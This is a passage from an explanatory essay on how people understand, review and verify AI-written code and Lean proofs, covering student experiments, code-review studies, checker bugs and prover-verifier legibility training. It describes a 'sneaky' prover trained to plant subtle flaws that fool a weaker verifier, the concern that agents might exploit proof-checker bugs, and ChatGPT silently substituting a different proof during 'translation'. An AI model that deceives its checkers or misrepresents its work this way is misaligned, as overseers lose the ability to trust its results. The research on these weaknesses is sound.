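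However, the two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which anyone editing the program needs to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent teaches people how a website behaves but not how its code works. The first explanation is doubtful, since both groups got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

The agent users' games were more complete, which might have made the questions about them harder. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for completeness, but they didn't adjust for length. The agent users' main program files averaged 125 lines and the chatbot users' averaged 83, so the agent users had about 50% more code to understand. Some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from who wrote the code.

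### Whether weaker understanding hurt later work

In the last task, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a way to win by occupying all four corners, different colours for the two players' symbols, and a reset button. Everyone now used the chatbot, so the students who had relied on the agent had to write code themselves.

The two groups did about equally well, plausibly because two effects cancelled out. In a statistical model, the agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with a better program and lost about 20 from understanding it less. But the researchers could not assign understanding at random, so students who understood their code may have been better programmers to begin with. The 12-question quiz used to adjust for skill is a rough measure.

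Equal results might be good enough for a manager, since the agent users also finished the first task faster. But a better starting program helps only while it works. Repairing it after an unexpected failure depends much more on understanding the code, and the extension task didn't test that kind of repair.

### Careful reviewing and shorter code

Some agent users clicked to accept the changes in each file, while others let edits through automatically by typing their next request. The seven students who accepted changes file by file got 78 percent of the questions right on average, compared with 62 percent for the six who let edits through automatically. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the skills quiz, at 71 percent compared with 60, which could explain part of the difference, but they still came out ahead in an analysis that adjusted for this. Even so, they scored below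 the average for students who had written their own code.

Students whose agent had written fewer lines, with a smaller share of comments, also tended to understand their code better. Shorter code may be easier to understand, but the correlation could easily have another cause. One student's agent added styling that the task didn't call for. A student who kept the agent under control might get a shorter program and also know more about it.

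The finding about comments is odd because some students said comments had helped them. One said that comments showed where to add a feature, but that not having fully reviewed the code "made it much harder to understand everything". Comments may help people find the right place in the code without helping them understand how the parts work together.

Balepur and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, since only 27 students used the agent. The main result is also limited, because the students were working for extra credit on one small game and had little reason to care how it worked once it ran. A professional who is on call for when the program fails would probably read more. GPT-4.1 was also old by the time the experiment appeared. A newer agent might write clearer code, but it would also need less help from the student, who might then learn even less.

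The students supervised an agent, and none of them had to understand a game that another person had written. So the experiment shows that people understand code better when they write it, but it doesn't show that AI-written code is harder to understand than a colleague's. A third group would have tested this by answering the same questions about another student's finished game.

### What reviewers ask about

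Reviewers' questions give some indication of how they deal with unfamiliar code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, had an AI model classify the opening comments of 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. People reviewing human-written code were trying to understand the change in 31 percent of these comments, for example by asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17 percent for agent-written code. The share of comments containing any question was also lower for agent-written code, at about 23 percent compared with about 43 percent.

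Reviewers may ask fewer questions about agents' code because the changes are simpler or come with fuller descriptions, rather than because reviewers have stopped trying to understand it. Agents' and people's changes may also differ in project, programming language and size. Zhong and colleagues could identify an agent only by its account name, so they counted code that a person generated with AI and submitted from their own account as human-written. Only about 6,500 of the conversations were human reviews of code from an agent's account.

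Reviewers may also ask fewer questions because they treat an agent as something to instruct, not as a colleague who had reasons for writing the code that way. The share of comments that proposed a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness rose from 12 percent on human-written code to 33 percent on agent-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) supports this explanation, since according to Rahman and colleagues it found that people reviewing agents' pull requests often guide the agent instead of independently inspecting its code. This seems the most likely explanation for at least part of the fall in questions, because if agents' code were just simpler, reviewers would have less to correct as well as less to ask about.

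Reviewers discussed the agents' code rather than simply approving it. Their conversations were on average 12 percent longer than those about human-written code, though some of the extra discussion achieved little. For example, one agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering.

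When reviewers ask fewer questions, it can cause trouble later, even if they understood the change. Bacchelli and Bird cite a study by Sutherland and Venolia, which found that review discussions are largely explanations of the reasons for a design. When a reviewer asks why and the author answers, the next person to edit that code can read the exchange. An instruction to the agent records what the reviewer wanted, but often not the reason.

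AI reviewers are unlikely to fill this gap. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or reported defects, and almost none asked about the purpose of a change. Projects adopted 17 percent of the AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 57 percent of those from human reviewers. In a sample of the AI suggestions that projects didn't adopt, the most common reason was that the suggestion was wrong.

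### How lost intent might affect a reviewer

Practitioners often blame their difficulties on code that comes with no explanation of why it was written that way. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 public documents, mostly Reddit threads and engineering blogs, and had AI models label a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. The researchers then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a map of 26 factors and 67 links between them. One factor, which they call opacity, is that nobody formed the intention behind the code, so nobody can explain why it is the way it is.

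They propose that lost intent harms review in three ways. It makes reviewers less efficient, because they have to work out what the code is for before they can judge it. It makes them less effective even when they try hard, because they have no standard for calling the result wrong if they don't know what somebody wanted. It also lowers their motivation. One practitioner called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable".

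The booking function shows how the first two could work. Someone reviewing the longer version has to work out its rule for back-to-back bookings, then guess whether anyone intended it. If the pull request stated the rule, the reviewer could test one pair of back-to-back bookings to see whether the code followed it. The reviewer would know what to check, even though the function would be no easier to read.

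The map also includes causes unrelated to lost intent. Reviewers tend to skim when they have many changes to review. AI-written code tends to look clean and conventional, which can make reviewers less careful, although those who distrust AI tend to read more closely. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a vicious circle in which people who review hastily learn less about the code and so are less prepared for the next review.

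This is a proposed theory built from opinions, and the researchers present it that way. People who post about AI tend to have strong views, some posts come from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written some of them. A claim that appears in hundreds of posts may be popular without being true. But researchers could test the part about lost intent with a simple experiment. They could plant faults in an agent's change, give half the reviewers a short note from the person who requested the change, and count the faults each group found.

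### When the tests already pass

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (spinellis.gr, 2026) that a passing test suite can remove a reason to understand the code. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. A working change is therefore some evidence that its author understood the code. When an agent submits a change that already passes its tests, the reviewer can accept it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal the mistake.

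Spinellis thinks people now need more understanding than before, but are poor judges of whether they have it. He cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how a sewing machine or a can opener works in much more detail than they can. People also tend to trust automated systems too readily, and an AI system's faulty code usually looks plausible.

The old safeguard was never very strong, since even the booking function's tests would pass an edit by someone who didn't understand its loop. Reviewers have always been able to approve a colleague's change without proving that they understood it, but now the author may not have understood it either.

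The evidence on whether people know how well they understand code is more mixed than Spinellis suggests. In Scalabrino's experiment, people quite often said they understood a method and then failed the questions about it. But in *(Im)Paired Programming*, students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores. Those who used the agent recognised that they understood less and preferred it anyway, so overestimating their understanding was less of a problem for them than having no reason to improve it.

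*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that only a quarter of 116 survey respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The second figure would be more informative alongside a comparable one for human-written code, since most programmers have surely accepted buggy code from a colleague too.

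Reviewers nevertheless say they are stricter with AI. Of the 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 44 percent would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. They were also less willing to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change. These answers conflict with the idea that passing tests makes reviewers complacent, but the survey asked about human and AI changes on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast them. Reviewers may also act differently from how they answered after months of reviewing agents' pull requests.

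### What happens as the reviews pile up

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects during 2025. The share of approvals rose from 30 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 37 percent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical size of the pull requests hardly changed, and approvals of human-written ones in the same projects fell.

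Yu and colleagues think the reviewers got used to approving agents' work as their workload grew. The typical wait for a review rose from about 4 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing queue. But the agents also improved during 2025, so the reviewers may have approved more code and commented less because it had fewer faults. The researchers did not measure the code's quality.

Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. In their sample of projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Both findings can be true, because more of the agents' changes may now get a review while reviewers give each one less attention. Yu's data also end at about the time Agarwal's trend begins, so reviewers may have become more careful later.

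### The text, the author or the volume

If reviewers struggle because the code itself is hard to read, projects should insist on shorter and simpler code. The case for this is modest, since it rests on Singh's finding about complexity and the correlation among 27 students, and typical functions from recent models don't seem much harder to read than human ones. Simpler code would help most with large or tangled changes.

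There is better evidence that people understand code less well when they haven't written it. The students were randomly assigned, so this is more than a correlation, though the extra length of the agents' code may account for some of the gap. The reviewers at Microsoft had the same difficulty with human-written code, so it isn't peculiar to AI. Those reviewers need a written reason for the change, or a person who followed the work closely enough to explain it, because they couldn't learn why somebody wanted the change from tidier code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change arrives without reasons, validation or an owner.

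Whether reviewers can make up for not having written the code probably depends on how much of it they have to review. A reviewer with an hour can trace an unfamiliar function and ask about it, but one with forty more changes waiting will look at the test results and move on. Clear code and good explanations would speed up review, but nobody will understand more than before if the time saved goes into generating more changes. The remedy is to limit how many changes each person has to review, or to give reviewers more time.

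These remedies can conflict. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody approves one agent's work out of habit. But rotation would also send changes to people who don't know the files, and those reviewers take longer and notice less. Recording the reasons for a change avoids this problem and takes little effort, because whoever asked the agent for the change has usually written some of them down in the request. A project could require contributors to attach that request to the pull request, with a sentence or two on why they wanted the change.

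## What a machine-checked proof establishes when nobody has read it

A machine-checked proof that nobody has read is better evidence than passing tests, but "Lean has verified it" can still mean less than it seems to.

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any claim that a proof has been checked in Lean. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a fault in the checker? He was thinking particularly of AI-written code, because perhaps nobody has read it.

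### A misstated Fermat theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like this theorem but isn't. Slightly rearranged, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because this line only defines a claim without proving it. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake quickly.

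The mistake is also fairly harmless. A false statement has no valid proof, so an AI system trying to prove it would get stuck, and somebody would probably find out why. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Anthropic's AI-written proof of the theorem, which Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, examines, deals with zero by requiring each of the three numbers to be greater than 0. In the following constructed version, somebody has written the first of those conditions backwards:

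```lean
theorem empty_fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) (ha : a < 0) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem applies to no numbers. The last line uses that fact to prove the theorem, and Lean accepts the proof.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made a subtler mistake of this kind. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis instead required only that subtracting the even number from the sum of the two primes gives 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0, so 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20, because 6 − 20 comes out as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof because the altered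 statement is true, even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

### An empty definition in honest work

The same thing can happen unintentionally. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes a month-long project in which a mathematician directed Claude Code as it wrote Lean proofs. The Vlasov equation describes how a very large number of interacting particles behave on average. Proving anything about its solutions first required a definition of a solution.

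The usual definition is indirect. It uses a "test function", which is smooth and equals zero outside some bounded region, to compute a weighted average of the particles. The equation gives the rate at which that average should change. A solution is anything whose average changes at that rate for every test function.

To express "smooth", the project used a mathlib symbol that had once meant "infinitely differentiable" but by then meant "analytic", which is stricter. An analytic function that is zero outside a bounded region must be zero everywhere, so the only test function left was the zero function. For that function the prediction is always 0 = 0, so anything counted as a solution, and a theorem that the particles solve the equation was trivially true.

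The code compiled throughout, and the project's automatic checks for missing proofs and extra assumptions could not have detected the problem. Miller found it by reading the definition and running a thirty-second query, and then had to correct the symbol in twelve places.

Even a careful reader might have missed this, because the line would have looked right to anyone who remembered the old meaning. One safeguard is to ask for a proof that the definition excludes something, such as a proof that a particular motion of the particles is not a solution. No such proof exists under the faulty definition. An AI system could look for these proofs with little effort, but somebody still has to decide which examples the definition should exclude.

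### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

A computer can check whether code compiles, but the largest proofs need a powerful one. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about 13 million lines long. He ran it in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because unread code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

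His caution about the files matches the official advice in Lean's manual, which groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to mislead the user or damage the system.

Requiring such large machines weakens one of the main attractions of formal proof, which is that anyone can repeat the check. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions a proof of another theorem that is already over 50 million lines long, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He says the present method of rechecking proofs with outside checkers won't work at that size. If only a handful of organisations can run the check, everyone else will have to trust their results.

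Lean code that compiles may still prove something other than the theorem it is said to prove. In guidance on when to believe a Lean proof of an open problem, Rute (2025) points out that a file can declare contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the line stating the theorem can look correct even though the proof is worthless. A file can also add an axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof. Rute doesn't rule this out for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

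A tool called comparator deals with both problems. Somebody writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The AI system's code goes in a separate "solution" file. According to Lean's documentation, if the tool succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge. The user also lists the axioms the proof may use, normally just Lean's three standard ones. The guarantee depends on a working sandbox and a correct kernel, but a person only has to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses.

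### Faults in the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that DeMillo and Lipton cite because Lean's kernel accepted it. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), published on 1 August, explains what went wrong, and the details are partly reassuring.

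The fault was in how the kernel handled certain data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the kernel dropped that parameter without checking it. Somebody could hide a nonsensical term there and use it to prove a contradiction, and from that anything else. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the term, but the code sent the definition straight to the kernel.

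The independent checker nanoda missed the false proof because of a second, unrelated bug. Nanoda checked the neglected parameter but failed to verify a type name elsewhere, and the hidden term relied on that failure. Nanoda's developers had fixed this bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

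Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction three days after the false disproof appeared, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. But a disproof of Collatz would be a major result, so experts had good reason to look closely. A false proof of an obscure lemma that everyone already believed might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

On 30 July, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that independent checkers are not worth the effort. Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Such cases appeared almost immediately. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more faults, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught all the faults the system found. These cases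 came from a deliberate search rather than from published false proofs, but they are good evidence that a second checker helps.

Lean's developers have since added stronger checkers. Claude wrote one called con-leche under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, together with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming that ordinary set theory is. A compiler bug could still make con-leche unreliable, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument somewhat circular. But this would matter only if that proof, though written in good faith, had triggered an unknown kernel bug that hid a real fault in con-leche.

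People also worry that an AI agent might look for a bug in the checker because that is easier than proving the theorem. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The misstatements and empty definitions above needed no bug, so they are probably the more common danger.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 was a severe test of Buzzard's questions. It had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and no paper explained it. By 23:51 UTC that day, two independent kernels had accepted the whole proof, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

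Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the exported proof. To confirm what it proved, the community wrote a file containing only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and importing only mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both matched that statement to Alpöge's theorem. Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside developers then checked the exported proof, where malicious code from the original files could not run. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, where nanoda alone examined 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. The Waterloo check also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

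Nobody had to follow the argument. People did have to trust mathlib's statement, which was easy because experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it. The statement is about the zeta function, ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests each of these exceptions by removing it. The exception for negative even numbers is necessary, because ζ is zero at all of them and their real parts are not ½. The exception for 1 covers a point where ζ is mathematically undefined. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so mathlib's version of ζ takes an arbitrary one there. When the number theorist David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it had no exception for 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg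 pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the exception makes no difference.

This argument over a single clause is good evidence that people had read the statement carefully, and it took place before there was a proof to defend. Alpöge used mathlib's statement unchanged, so neither he nor Claude could have accidentally made it easier to prove.

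His release contains four more theorems, three of them about Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to ζ. The statements of those three are new, so people have scrutinized them much less. All the statements together are still only about twenty lines long. Their meaning depends on definitions in mathlib, which can change from one version to the next, as the Vlasov project found.

### Long proofs and long statements

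When Alpöge announced the proof, he said his unpublished draft was more than 250,000 pages long, which was partly a joke. Three days later he gave the real figure as 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, "so I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx" ("lengthmaxx" is internet slang for making something as long as possible). It isn't clear whether he meant only the written version or the Lean code too, but he bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. In the announcement, Alpöge had already warned that the argument might contain "strange suboptimal choices" and predicted that shorter arguments would follow fairly quickly.

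Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter rewrite, whose most compact edition is about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein reports that its five theorems have exactly the same statements as the original's, and that six kernels accepted it. Someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true therefore has the same twenty lines to read, whether the proof has 76,000 lines or 17 million. The longer proof takes more computing time to check, and its length matters a great deal to anyone who wants to understand the argument, but it doesn't make the result harder to believe.

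When a theorem's formal statement is long, it can be hard to know what a machine-checked proof has established. In 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. By the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in mathlib, so the statement depends on definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines that a person would have to read to know what Axiom has proved, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

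He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. This is a good argument, but it covers only mistakes that make the statement too strong, like the one in the misstated Fermat theorem. If an entry on the list let in groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be easier to prove, and if every group satisfied that entry, the whole classification would be trivial. A reader could look for that mistake without understanding the proof, and could also ask for proofs of known facts about each definition, such as how many elements the group has.

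Even that evidence is missing for a conjecture nobody has proved. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in mathlib. If an AI system produced a proof of that statement, mathematicians would have to read those lines, or trust somebody who had, to know whether it had solved the problem. As more definitions enter mathlib and experts review them, statements like this will get shorter.

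How much someone must read to accept a machine-checked theorem depends on the statement and the definitions under it, and hardly at all on the proof. For theorems like Fermat's that need few definitions, this supports the view that a machine check can replace reading. A machine check is much less helpful for verifying a program with a long specification, such as the French railway payroll. People haven't studied the payroll rules for centuries, so a wrong one is less likely to stand out.

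A statement can follow a problem's official wording and still miss the question people had in mind, and a proof checker can't settle whether it does. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett writes that OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

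A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't verify its main theorem. Of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026, about 290 have Lean code for their theorems. Buzzard found that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which leaves roughly a third of the 722 with code that does.

One of the 38 is a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the middle of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls this impressive in itself. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

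OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, but a reader who saw Lean code beside a paper could easily assume more. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI released the papers before some of the formal proofs were complete. He also stresses that nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of the remaining papers, although he had no reason to expect those papers to fail.

OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. One would expect this if formal proof works, since a checker catches slips like a wrong sign that a tired referee misses. But three papers is a small sample, and people may have found this error first because they were looking at those papers.

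Overstatement is not limited to large companies. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own claims of machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved. The kernels could not catch these errors because they check only the proofs, not the site's descriptions of them. The site has corrected the statements.

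### When the written proof is a different proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the proof in a paper can be wrong even when the paper's main theorem matches its Lean statement and every checker accepts the Lean proof.

Their simplest example concerns the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, which factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. At *x* = 0 this factorisation gives −1, but the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might think the original argument was sound.

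An AI system that turns a written proof into Lean can produce a proof that departs from the original, because it keeps revising its attempt until the checker accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the result still follows the text. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system can get a proof accepted only by departing from the text.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs *m* + 5, which is a weaker result. To get *m* + 4, the paper breaks the second function into waves. If *m* + 4 of that function's derivatives are bounded, a wave of frequency *k* has a size of at most about 1/*k*^(*m*+4). Taking *m* derivatives multiplies this by *k*^*m*, and another step in the construction can multiply it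 by *k* again. This leaves terms of about 1/*k*³, whose sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof reuses a cruder estimate based on 1/*k*⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

The paper's stronger claim looks correct, although no checker has confirmed it. The final theorem still holds, because Lean proves it from the weaker version. The other mismatch, in a bound involving pressure, is larger. The Lean code uses a different method, avoids a published theorem that the paper cites, and proves a bound with an extra quantity. The paper's bound does not follow directly from the Lean bound.

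Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows its main theorem to be correct. Their argument is only a reason not to treat the paper as refereed. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's pressure bound in other work can't rely on the Lean check for it, and will have to read the paper's proof or use the Lean version of the bound.

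There is limited evidence on how often such differences hide real mistakes, but Asher's study of Anthropic's Fermat proof is a useful test. Asher had one AI agent compare parts of the published papers with the Lean code, and a second agent challenge its findings. The code follows the broad strategy of the classical proof, but many intermediate results differ from those in the papers. Some cover only the special curves the proof needs, and others use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error in the papers or the code. However, mathematicians had been studying those papers for about thirty years, so a similar comparison could easily find errors in a new AI-written paper that nobody has refereed.

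Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem. If they are right, no AI system can guarantee a faithful translation of every possible text. But a mathematician can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, just as programmers often prove that particular programs stop. Their examples suggest that AI systems can help with such comparisons, since ChatGPT found each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in a little over three minutes, though confirming them by hand took much longer.

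Authors could make a written proof easier to compare with its code by writing the two to match. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes that each named idea in the text should correspond to one definition in the code, and that "by Lemma *L*" in the text should correspond to a use of *L* in the code. A tool can then list the places where the names disagree, but it can't guarantee that the two arguments are the same. The written proof also has to be longer and more explicit than mathematicians are used to.

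The argument is strongest where the Lean code leaves out the main theorem, as with the 38 OpenAI papers. Readers then have only the written proof and must referee it like any other. The argument does not apply to Alpöge's original release, which had no written proof to mistranslate. But it will apply to every readable guide that people or AI systems write from the Lean code, because a guide can misdescribe a correct proof and the checker cannot detect the mistake.

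## Whether a readable version can be trained for or written afterwards

When an AI system's work is hard to follow, its developers can train later versions to write more clearly, or somebody can explain or rewrite the finished work. In the best-known experiment, training for clarity made the system somewhat less accurate. Explaining the work afterwards doesn't change the original, but somebody has to check that the explanation is accurate.

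### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

The best-known experiment is reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school math word problems, at first rewarding it only for right answers. The model got more problems right, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible.

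The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could judge. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. They wanted completeness, which means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. They also wanted soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any model like the prover could write. Real models can only approximate these two properties.

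The prover is told either to play a helpful role and explain a correct solution, or to play a "sneaky" role and insert a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

Each round of training starts with the verifier. The researchers give it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds, and train it to score the right ones higher. Then they train the prover by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If *V′* is zero or less, the reward is −1. If *V′* is positive, the reward is *V′* when the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −*V′* when it doesn't. The scores in this example are invented:

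| Verifier's score | *V′* | Answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | right | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | wrong | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | right | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is right but unconvincing, and the helpful prover loses as much for it as for the convincing wrong one above it, because a solution now has to be both right and convincing.

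A round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's right ones do. Those wrong solutions go into the training data for the next verifier, so the same trick is unlikely to work again. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a trick that worked.

### The effect on human judges and on accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues also tested people, collecting almost 16,000 judgements from 75 participants who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end they did as well on these as on solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved fewer problems. By contrast, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports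 that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions heavily optimised for right answers as on less optimised ones.

The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained solely for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put their final accuracies at 60 and 80 percent, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax.

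It is encouraging that writing for a small model also helped people, even though the training used no human ratings of clarity. But the judges only had to say whether a short solution to a school problem was right. Someone who takes over a program also needs to know why it works that way and what a change would break, and the experiment didn't test either.

The method also depends on choosing a verifier of a suitable size. Training became unstable and the solutions were poor when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main runs. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. Nobody knows what size of model would stand in well for a human programmer.

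The researchers also needed the right answer to every training problem. For code, passing the tests could count as a right answer, but training would then reward some incorrect programs that pass.

### Legibility training since 2024

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and a second could rewrite the solution to be readable. Kim and Lee tried this on similar problems with small, old models. They trained a solver only for right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier while keeping the same answer. Translation barely reduced accuracy, from 57.0 percent to 56.9 percent. A single model that they trained by a method like Kirchner's reached only 22.3 percent.

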